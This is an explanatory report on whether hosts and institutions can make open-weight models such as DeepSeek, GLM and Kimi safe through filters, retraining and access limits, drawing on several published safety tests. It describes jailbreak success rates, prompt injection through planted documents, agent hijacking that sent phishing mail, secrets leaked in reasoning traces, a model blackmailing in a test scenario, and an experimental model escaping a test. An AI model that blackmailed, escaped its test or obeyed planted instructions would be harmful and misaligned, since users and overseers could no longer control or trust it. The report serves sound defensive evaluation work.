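# Can intermediaries reliably make third-party open-weight AI models safe for institutional use?

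## What a host or institution can change in a model it did not make

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone can download, run and alter. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. Users often reach it through an intermediary, which is a cloud host, software company or institution that serves users with a model it did not originally train. A host is an intermediary that runs the model on its own or rented computers and provides access to it.

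The arrangement is already common. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* that more than 820 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by May 2025.

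### What a download contains

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each possible next word fragment. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 235 billion of them. Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, adjusts these same weights, so the weights file has no separate safety component that a hospital could inspect or replace.

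A developer that releases a model's weights may also publish the inference code, which PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* describes as the instructions that run the model. Developers usually don't release the training data or the training code. Having the data would help, but less than a programmer might expect, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its training text the way an engineer can read a program. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* warns against equating training data with source code.

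Documentation for open-weight models is patchy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a release, and 75.2% of the models had fields about safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Many safety sections contained only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of how it was tested or which attacks overcame its refusals. Download counts had almost no relation to how much the cards disclosed.

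Full safety tests are rarer still. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports of ten leading model families released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss included results from tests in which testers deliberately retrained the model to do harm. Developers may have run tests they did not report, but an intermediary cannot rely on results it has not seen.

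### One request through a hospital

An intermediary can build a system around a model's weights. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server and opens inside Epic, the hospital's patient-records system.

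When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's history, Epic issues an access token, a digital pass limited to that doctor's role and that patient. The application uses the token to collect allergies, medications and up to 20 internal documents, and adds them to the question. The model processes all of this and may call a tool, such as a search of a local copy of selected medical literature. Any results go back into the model before it answers. The doctor sees the answer with a list of the sources consulted. Griot and colleagues describe no filter for harmful content, so the table shows filters where a hospital that wanted them would normally install them.

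| Step | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User | A doctor opens the assistant and types a question | The hospital, which decides who has access |
| Application | Software gathers records and assembles the full prompt | The hospital, within the permissions that Epic enforces |
| Input filter | Software checks the prompt and may block it | The hospital, or the company that supplies the filter |
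| Model | The weights turn the prompt into an answer or a tool call | Alibaba trained the weights; the hospital picks the version and runs it |
| Tools | Searches or other actions return results to the model | The hospital, which decides what each tool can reach |
| Output filter | Software checks the answer before the doctor sees it | The hospital, or the company that supplies the filter |

Where the filters are placed matters, because one that checks only the doctor's question doesn't check the 20 documents or anything a tool returns later.

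Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), since expanded to cover the whole supply chain, divides the work among model providers (the developers), adapters who retrain a model for a purpose, hosting services, and application developers who build it into products. Under the guidance, model providers should filter training data and test for misuse, adapters and application developers should add safeguards for the particular use, and hosts that run the model should watch how people use it. A deployer is the institution that puts the finished system in front of its users. Saint-Luc is host, application developer and deployer at once. A smaller clinic that rented the model from a cloud company and bought the application from a software firm would control little beyond who logs in and which records it connects.

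### Filter, retrain, limit access

An intermediary has three measures at its disposal, and they act on different parts of this path.

A filter, also called a guardrail, is software outside the model that checks requests or responses and blocks some of them. It does not change the weights, so any request it misses reaches the original model. Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their agenda for open-weight safety because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without one. That objection mostly does not apply within an institution, because a doctor at Saint-Luc reaches the model through the application and has no copy to run elsewhere. The intermediary can therefore restore a control that the public release removed, but only for its own users.

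Safety retraining is further training of a released model to change which requests it refuses or how it answers. It alters the weights but leaves much of what the model learned earlier in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it. In one case, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid such a technique. Keeping hazardous material out of the original training data is more robust, but only the developer can do that. Retraining on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that trains a model on its own discharge letters to improve its writing style would have to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

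A host or institution can limit which records, tools and networks a model can reach. At Saint-Luc the assistant can retrieve only what the doctor using it may already view. Epic checks this permission outside the model, so a cleverly worded prompt cannot expand it. But the limit does not prevent the assistant from stating a wrong dose when it summarizes records the doctor may read. Access matters most when a model works as an agent, taking actions through tools as well as writing text. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, and pointed to an agent's permissions and to sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which it can run.

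### Four meanings of "safe"

A claim that an intermediary has made a model safe can mean any of four things:

1. Users cannot get help with serious harm, such as making a weapon. The opponent here is the user, whose usual instrument is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.
2. Users are not harmed by answers. Nobody need intend anything bad; the model gives a wrong diagnosis, or leaves out an allergy.
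3. Outsiders cannot divert the system. The danger is agent hijacking: instructions hidden in data, such as an email, that divert a model acting for a user.
4. The model has no conditional defects, meaning faults that appear only in certain contexts, such as when the user seems to belong to a particular group.

Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. Yang and colleagues ran both of the first two kinds of test on early-2025 models, through public services and not through any hospital's own system. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for medical disinformation on 50 occasions, trying jailbreaks where it declined, and got it in 49. They also gave the model 47 real admission notes and asked, in good faith, for a diagnosis. It was right on 30. A filter that recognises requests for disinformation might have stopped most of the 49. It would have passed the 17 missed diagnoses, because a plausible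 wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. (OpenAI's GPT-4o in its reasoning mode, a closed model, also scored 30 of 47, so openness was not the cause.)

Attackers could also hijack Saint-Luc's assistant through the documents it can read. These include letters and reports from outside institutions, many of them PDFs, that arrive over a regional exchange. A sentence planted in one of them would reach the model in the same prompt as the doctor's question. The effect would depend on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only search and summarise might mislead the doctor, but an attacker could do far more with one that could send messages or change prescriptions.

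Conditional defects are the hardest of the four to find from outside, because a test that omits the triggering context won't detect them. Some arise by accident from training data, while others are backdoors, hidden behaviours that somebody planted. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, and that any one party in the chain can introduce a harmful behaviour.

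### What "reliable" has to mean

No filter or retrained model is perfect, so a promise of safety is useful only if it includes a failure rate and the conditions under which that rate applies. A safeguard counts as reliable here if the rate still holds under adaptive attack and after model updates.

The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim in a given test, measures safety against jailbreaks and hijacking. An error rate measures the safety of ordinary answers. Evaluating a filter also requires its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests or responses that it wrongly blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. Even a 5% false positive rate would have blocked about a thousand of the 20,225 messages that users at Saint-Luc sent in about five months of hospital-wide service, if all the messages had been harmless.

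The size of the test matters too. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the usual 95% upper limit on *p* after a test with no failures, which is close to 3/*n*. A test of 300 attempts with no failures is thus compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or about 200 failures across Saint-Luc's messages.

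That arithmetic holds only if future requests resemble the test. The stated conditions matter because a rate measured on short English questions with no tools is weak evidence about long French conversations over patient files. Attackers also deliberately send requests unlike those in the test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defence under test. A fixed list of known attacks lacks this adjustment, and a vendor may already have used the list to build the filter. An attacker who finds one wording that works will use it every time, so a success rate averaged over a list then means very little. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual methods for evaluating open-weight safeguards can make them look more durable than they are.

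The last condition is updates, where a downloaded model has an advantage because its weights change only when the institution changes them. Test results therefore stay valid longer than they would for a remote service that the supplier can revise at will. Saint-Luc tests each new model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on internal tasks, then lets selected physicians try it before releasing it to everyone. This is good practice for checking answer quality, but exam questions do not measure resistance to attack. A hospital that promised such resistance would also have to repeat its attack tests on each new model.

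### Why an intermediary might be trusted, and why not

The argument for intermediaries is that they know how a model will be used, while a developer releasing it publicly has to guess. A hospital, for example, knows who its users are, what they ask and which mistakes would hurt a patient. How much a model should refuse also depends on the setting. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate, because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

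An intermediary that runs an open-weight model for others can also monitor its use directly, as Partnership on AI observes, whereas the developer loses sight of the model once it is downloaded. The intermediary can change a filter as soon as a new jailbreak appears, while a developer's corrected weights help only those who install them. But access to conversations does not guarantee that anyone reviews them. Saint-Luc's users rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies in routine service, and Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital may need to sample conversations or use a second model to detect unsafe ones.

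The argument against relying on intermediaries is that they did not see how the model was trained. According to Casper and colleagues, Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 devotes one to three sentences to selecting data for safety and does not mention tests of deliberate tampering. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in any standard form, so a buyer cannot tell which models' refusal behavior a model has learned. An intermediary can test for every fault it thinks of, but it has no training record to suggest where else to look.

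Customers of closed models have not seen the training either, but one company holds the training records, runs the model and monitors the traffic, and it can be asked to answer for all three. With an open-weight model, these roles are split among different parties. According to Tse and colleagues, it remains unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful ends. European law does now place duties on some companies that modify or sell another company's model.

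Institutions have not always used the advantages they have. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the public statements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to June 2025 and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them, most often meant to help with diagnosis. The hospitals mentioned an assessment before launch for 21 of the 58 deployments and named risks for five. No hospital explained how it had tested. Some may well have tested more than they published, but outsiders cannot check.

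## DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 tested before any protection is added

A hospital that has not tested its own system can still look up how the model it downloaded behaves without added protection. Two government institutes, a nonprofit and a cloud company published such tests of Chinese open-weight models in 2026. The models' results differ considerably, and the comparisons with closed models are less direct than they look.

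### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding a filter, so it tested the model an intermediary would start with. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February.

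To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each stated a malicious purpose, because defenders also ask ordinary security questions. CAISI first sent the requests plainly, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed, and therefore less useful to an attacker.

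GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and level of detail but not accuracy, so the result does not show how useful the answers would have been.

GLM-5.2's safeguards performed worst on ten tasks that had the model work as an agent, over as many as 300 turns, to build exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The model never refused. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't framed as malicious. An intermediary could easily reproduce this gap by using a filter that looks for malicious wording, which would let the same tasks through.

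CAISI tested agent hijacking in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted hostile instructions in one of the three. For each combination of attacker's goal and hiding place, it picked whichever of 31 public attacks was most effective in a trial run, then measured that attack on new scenarios. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an adaptive attack, using software that searched for new wordings to use against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. The adaptive test covered only one goal and one hiding place, so it gives little indication of how GLM-5.2 would fare with other goals. But the absence of hijackings in the first test is even weaker evidence, and CAISI had argued after earlier experiments that hijacking tests need to be adaptive.

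The results are much better than those for the DeepSeek models of a year earlier. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The two evaluations used different tests and covered models from different developers, so they do not establish a trend, but they show that the category "Chinese open-weight model" is too broad to tell a buyer how secure a particular model is.

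### How much of the gap is a missing filter

In the 2026 safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI ran the Claude and GPT models through their makers' services, with the same filters that the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) with no added filters. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between renting a closed model and running an open one without filters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap an intermediary would close by installing its own filter.

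Training explains some of the difference, because GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models when none of them had a filter. But newer evidence suggests that when closed models refuse hacking requests, the refusals come mostly from filters. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) split each of 430 tasks based on software flaws into three requests: explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. It counted every explanation as safe and every working attack as risky. Three security experts rated the demonstrations by how much more work it would take to turn them into working attacks.

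Of the seven closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the maker's filter or from an automatic switch to another model when the filter fired. The three open-weight models received 1,290 requests each. GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. A filter at MiMo's host produced all ten of its refusals. Where Saebo and colleagues could check the results, the open-weight models completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests.

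The 99.5% probably overstates what filters add. A filter that stops a request first hides what the model would have done, and the closed models might have refused many of these requests themselves. Still, the figures suggest that a host could supply much of the protection the open models lack in this field. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Those five blocked all the demonstrations, including 157 that the experts had rated as low-risk. A host that copied this policy would frustrate its customers' security staff, as commercial models frustrated Hugging Face's investigators last summer. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since the experts agreed on whether a demonstration was risky only 82% of the time.

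Filters can also act too late. In 12 cases involving two of the closed models, the agent had already left working code in its workspace before the refusal. A host that filters an agent would therefore have to check the agent's files as well as its messages.

Not all closed models have strong protection either. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 bought an attack that worked in every field tested. A jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. It also reported that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that some developer already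 defends against. A host could in principle install the same kinds of defence, though how well the filters on sale perform is a separate question.

The evidence that a filter would close the gap is weaker for hijacking, because none of these tests compared the same open weights with and without a filter against planted instructions.

### Fifteen minutes with DeepSeek V4-Pro

An open-weight model's refusal rate on direct requests can be nearly useless as a guide to how it behaves under attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so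 it did not give the vague answers that CAISI often got from GLM-5.2.

None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning, but they required different amounts of access:

- The quickest took about 15 minutes and needed only the ability to send the model a message. It succeeded every time.
- Another took about 45 minutes and also needed control of the system message, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. It succeeded 99.6% of the time.
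- The slowest took about 150 minutes and needed control of the start of the model's reply as well. It also succeeded 99.6% of the time.

An application like the one at Saint-Luc can block two of the attacks without a filter by not letting users write the system message or the start of the reply. A host that sells programmers direct access to the model may give them all three kinds of control. Restricting access does not prevent the 15-minute attack, however, because every user has to be able to send a message.

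Somebody had already shared that attack on social media for use against the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Struppek and colleagues reused it unchanged. A fixed text like this is the easiest kind of attack for an intermediary's filter to recognise, at least until somebody rewords it.

All the tests ran through DeepSeek's own online service, not on downloaded weights. Whatever filtering DeepSeek applied there did not stop the attacks, so an intermediary should not assume that the developer's service is safer than an unprotected copy it runs itself.

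The newest models show the same pattern. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's latest model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. The attack used the same short text throughout and required the attacker to control the start of the model's reply, which an application can prevent its users from doing.

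Moonshot had also tried a measure that does not depend on refusals. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before publishing the weights. Much of that ability remained. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

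The earlier Kimi K3 shows why ability matters here. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached between 28 and 29. The testers had switched off the US makers' filters to measure ability, so the gap doesn't measure how safe the closed models are for the public to use.

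An intermediary cannot count on a government test for each new release. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security in August 2026, called US government testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

### Why standard benchmarks look reassuring

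*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares published safety benchmark scores, which can make open-weight models look as safe as closed ones, with the results of adaptive attacks on the same models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh and published it. The study ends by recommending purpose-built guardrails and suggesting them as a next project, so Superagent.sh has an interest in finding that open models need them.

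Superagent.sh first ran standard public benchmarks in five areas: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting planted instructions, protecting secrets and staying faithful to a source. In the second stage, an attacking agent, itself running on GLM-5.2, studied each model's scores, tried an attack, and changed its approach when it failed. Superagent.sh counted a failure only if it happened again on a second run and passed a review for false alarms. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

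| Model | Standard benchmarks | Adaptive attacks | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 attempts |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

This is partly because the benchmarks are fixed lists of public questions. Developers can train models against them, and the questions do not change when a model refuses.

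Benchmarks also usually grade only the final answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the service often returns this reasoning trace along with the answer. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a secret and instructed never to reveal it in its final answer. The final answer was a harmless status message, but the reasoning trace contained the secret in full. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would have scored this as a pass.

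If a hospital's application discards the trace, a secret that appears only there goes no further. But if the application displays the trace, logs it or forwards it to other software, an output filter that reads only the answer will miss the leak. The adaptive scores count leaks in the trace together with leaks in the answer, so they overstate the danger for an institution that discards the trace.

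The scores are also rough because each model faced about a dozen attempts per area. Ubicloud notes that one more failure moves an area's score by about eight points. The difference between Kimi and Nemotron could easily be chance, but the gap between 6 failures in 60 attempts and 40 in 63 is much harder to attribute to chance, although the agent chose different attacks for each model.

Superagent.sh attributes the gap mostly to the filters around Claude, but says this is an interpretation it did not measure. There is some reason to doubt it, because the study gave no model credit for requests that a provider blocked before they reached the model, which should have removed part of the filters' advantage. In one example, Claude's reasoning trace also shows it identifying instructions hidden in a document and setting them aside. That looks like the result of training, which a host could not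 copy by adding a filter.

In another example, the testers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an encyclopedia entry that put the length of the Great Wall at 21,196 kilometres, followed by a planted editor's note that "corrected" it to 31,500. The model reported the false figure and cited the note. Most filters would miss this error, as they would a plausible wrong diagnosis, because neither looks like harmful content. In a hospital, a planted correction could change a drug dose.

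### The same weights on different hosts

The results of even a careful test may not apply to the model a customer gets, because hosts run the same weights differently. One common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at eight, so a host can run it on fewer chips. The rounding slightly alters the probabilities the model computes, which sometimes changes its answer.

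*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The six compressed versions scored on average 9 points lower on a mathematics competition than the 13 at full precision, but quick tests of general knowledge showed no gap. A hospital that checked a compressed model only with such quick tests might therefore miss the lower mathematical performance. Gao and colleagues did not test whether compression changes refusals. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an eight-bit version, apparently the one Z.ai itself serves, and checked for problems by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, which also measured ability and not safety.

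Hosts also control the text around a user's message. A prompt template joins the system message, the conversation and any documents into one sequence, with markers that show who wrote what. Refusal training uses a particular template, so a host that gets the markers wrong or adds its own instructions gives the model input it was not trained on. Small changes in wording can affect performance even on simple tasks. CAISI found that scores on mathematics tests fell by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for them.

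Hosts set different limits on how much text a model can take in at once. Among the versions of gpt-oss-120B, the amount of text the model could use accurately ranged from about 90,000 to 130,000 word fragments. If a host's software drops the oldest text to make room, it may remove the safety instructions at the start of a conversation first.

A routing service adds another source of variation by sending each request to whichever host best meets some target. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from the routing service AI Ping, where several of them work. In 77.1% of default settings, the router selected hosts for performance. A customer's requests could thus go to a host with a filter in the morning and to one without in the afternoon. (Saebo and colleagues avoided this by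 fixing each open-weight model to one host.)

Li and colleagues measured prices, speed, context limits, compatibility and errors. They did not measure safety, although they list added safety layers, altered prompts and retraining among the changes a host might make without changing the model's name. They also found that some hosts reported success and returned an empty reply when a request had failed. This affects safety work because a customer's software could not tell a fault from a real but empty answer.

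*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a one-person audit, comes closest to measuring how much the host matters for safety. It tested the same model on Moonshot's own service, with a filter active and reasoning switched on, and on the American host Together, with no filter and reasoning switched off. The refusal rate for harmless test prompts was 70% on Moonshot's service and 4% on Together, but many of Moonshot's "refusals" were empty replies from the filter. For harmful prompts, the rates were 98% and 86.5%.

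Other behaviour changed even more. In a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail somebody, Kimi K3 did so in 4% of 100 runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% at Together, depending on who graded the answers. Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning setting at the same time, so it is unclear from the audit which change was responsible. An intermediary could measure the filter's effect on its own system by keeping the host and reasoning setting fixed and sending the same prompts with the filter on and then off.

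## Amazon's filters around DeepSeek-R1 and how well cloud filters perform

The big cloud companies rent out filters alongside the models they host, so an institution doesn't have to write its own. Amazon offered filters with DeepSeek-R1 within days of the model's release.

### What Amazon recommended and what customers agreed to

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering it on January 30. BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* (2025), a reprint of the company's announcement, describes four ways to run it. Customers could get the full model through Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, or through SageMaker, which gives them more control over the infrastructure. The other two ways were for distilled versions, smaller models trained to imitate R1.

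AWS "highly" recommended adding its filter, Bedrock Guardrails, but did not require it. For the full model, the customer's own software had to send each prompt to the filter, wait for the verdict, pass the prompt to R1, and then send R1's answer to the filter as well. If a programmer forgot that last step, users would get unchecked answers without any visible sign of a fault.

In March AWS added a fully managed version of R1. The customer's software can name a guardrail in its request and Bedrock runs both checks, but the customer still has to set up the guardrail and attach it. Amazon now "strongly" recommended the filter and its tools for testing models. It said thousands of customers had already deployed R1 models, but did not say how many used a filter. Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* adds that AWS advised users to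 check the output for bias and monitor the results.

Other cloud companies adopted R1 at about the same time. The Stack's *DeepSeek R1 is now on AWS as hyperscalers move fast* reported that Google had quietly put R1 on its Vertex service. Microsoft later retrained the model.

The contract terms determine who is responsible for the output. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists DeepSeek's models both as sold by AWS and as "Third-Party Content" that comes with DeepSeek's own licence. AWS sells Google's Gemma models and a version of Qwen3-235B, the model that Saint-Luc runs, on the same basis, so these terms are not a special precaution against DeepSeek.

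A hospital that rented DeepSeek this way would take on these duties:

- It must make sure that its use is lawful, under AWS's Service Terms of May 2026.
- If it uses the model for decisions that affect someone's health, safety or basic rights, it must assess the risks and arrange human oversight, testing and other safeguards. AWS's Responsible AI Policy gives medical diagnosis as an example.
- It answers for what its users type and for what the model generates, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.
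- It bears any liability that arises from clinical use. Under the Service Terms, AWS's AI services are not medical devices, and AWS does not intend them to be used by themselves for clinical decisions.

The hospital must therefore do more than the announcements recommend. But the policy sets no maximum failure rate for its safeguards and does not require a filter from AWS or anyone else.

If someone sues a customer over copyright in the output of one of AWS's own models, such as Nova, AWS will defend the customer and pay any judgment. A customer can lose this protection by failing to switch on the available filters. DeepSeek's models are not on the list of covered services, so R1 customers don't have this protection whether or not they use filters.

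Renting a closed model adds only limited legal protection. Under its terms for Claude models on Bedrock, Anthropic will also defend customers against copyright claims, but it supplies answers "as is", does not warrant their accuracy, and limits most of its liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. A hospital would recover little under either contract if the model gave a wrong diagnosis.

AWS keeps responsibility for the security of its computers and network, which outside auditors test. It may also scan traffic automatically for abuse.

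### How a filter reaches a decision

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens to a request:

1. The guardrail checks the prompt against all the rules the customer has set up, in parallel.
2. If the prompt breaks a rule, the user gets a standard refusal message and no answer from the model.
3. If it passes, the model writes an answer and the guardrail checks that too.
4. If the answer breaks a rule, Bedrock replaces it with the refusal message or masks the offending details, such as a patient's phone number.
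5. If the answer passes, the user receives it unchanged.

Some rules are simple, such as a list of banned words. Content filters instead use a classifier, a model trained to sort text, to detect hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the model. The classifier rates its confidence that a text belongs to each category as none, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses how much confidence is enough to block the text. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four filter strengths, one of which turns the filter off. The table shows how the other three treat a text.

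| Classifier's confidence that the text is harmful | Filter at low strength | Filter at medium strength | Filter at high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Low | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

"High" is the strictest filter setting on Bedrock. On other services it is often the loosest, because the label refers to how much risk the customer will tolerate. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025 study of three cloud platforms by Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, describes this second convention as the common one. An administrator who moves from one cloud to another could easily choose the weakest filter while meaning to choose the strongest.

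The scales can differ too. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety runs one check for attacks on the model and another that rates how severe the text is in each harmful category, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). A mild but unmistakable insult would rate high for confidence and low for severity, so a medium setting could block it on Amazon's cloud and allow it on Microsoft's.

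Customers can also set different strengths for prompts and answers. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists "Detect (no action)" as the alternative to blocking. If a software company tells a hospital only that it uses Bedrock Guardrails, the hospital would still need to see the settings to know what the filters block.

An institution would also need to know when the filters were last tested. AWS automatically applies periodic updates to the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing. The updates help against new attacks, but they remove part of a downloaded model's advantage, because the filter around the fixed weights can change at any time.

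AWS also sells accuracy checks. One compares an answer with the documents the model received, and another compares it with rules the customer has uploaded, such as those in an operating manual. The document check might flag an allergy that is in a summary but not in the patient's records. It seems less likely to flag an allergy that the summary leaves out, and it could well pass a false "correction" planted in a document, since the answer would match its source.

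### Why a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold. If the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, plus the requests that score between those numbers. If 20 attacks and 300 harmless requests score in that range, the filter blocks 20 more attacks and 300 more harmless requests. Lowering the threshold therefore can't reduce either the share of attacks caught or the false positive rate.

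Harmless requests get middling scores because the text often doesn't show what the person wants. A doctor treating an overdose and somebody planning a poisoning may both ask how much of a drug is fatal. If their requests are worded identically, the requests get the same score, and no threshold will separate them. Information from outside the text, such as a doctor's login on an intensive-care ward, can separate them.

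A better classifier can catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests, because it gives the two groups scores that are further apart. Lowering the blocking threshold also catches more attacks, so a buyer who compares only how many attacks each product catches can't tell whether one has a better classifier or just a lower threshold.

### Unit 42's test of three cloud platforms

Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and advertises them on the study's page, so it has some interest in finding that the cloud companies' built-in filters are not enough. Unit 42 did not name the platforms it tested, and readers cannot match its results to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the results describe the filters from R1's first weeks on the cloud, not today's.

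The study used the same underlying model on all three platforms, with every relevant filter switched on at its strictest setting. The 1,000 harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, mathematics, code review requests and image descriptions. Some used alarming words innocently, such as one asking what "kill switch" means in software. The 123 malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and human reviewers had already confirmed that each had worked as a jailbreak.

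| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter, of 123 | 65 (52.8%) | 112 (91.1%) | 114 (92.7%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter, of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Harmful answers caught by the output filter, of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

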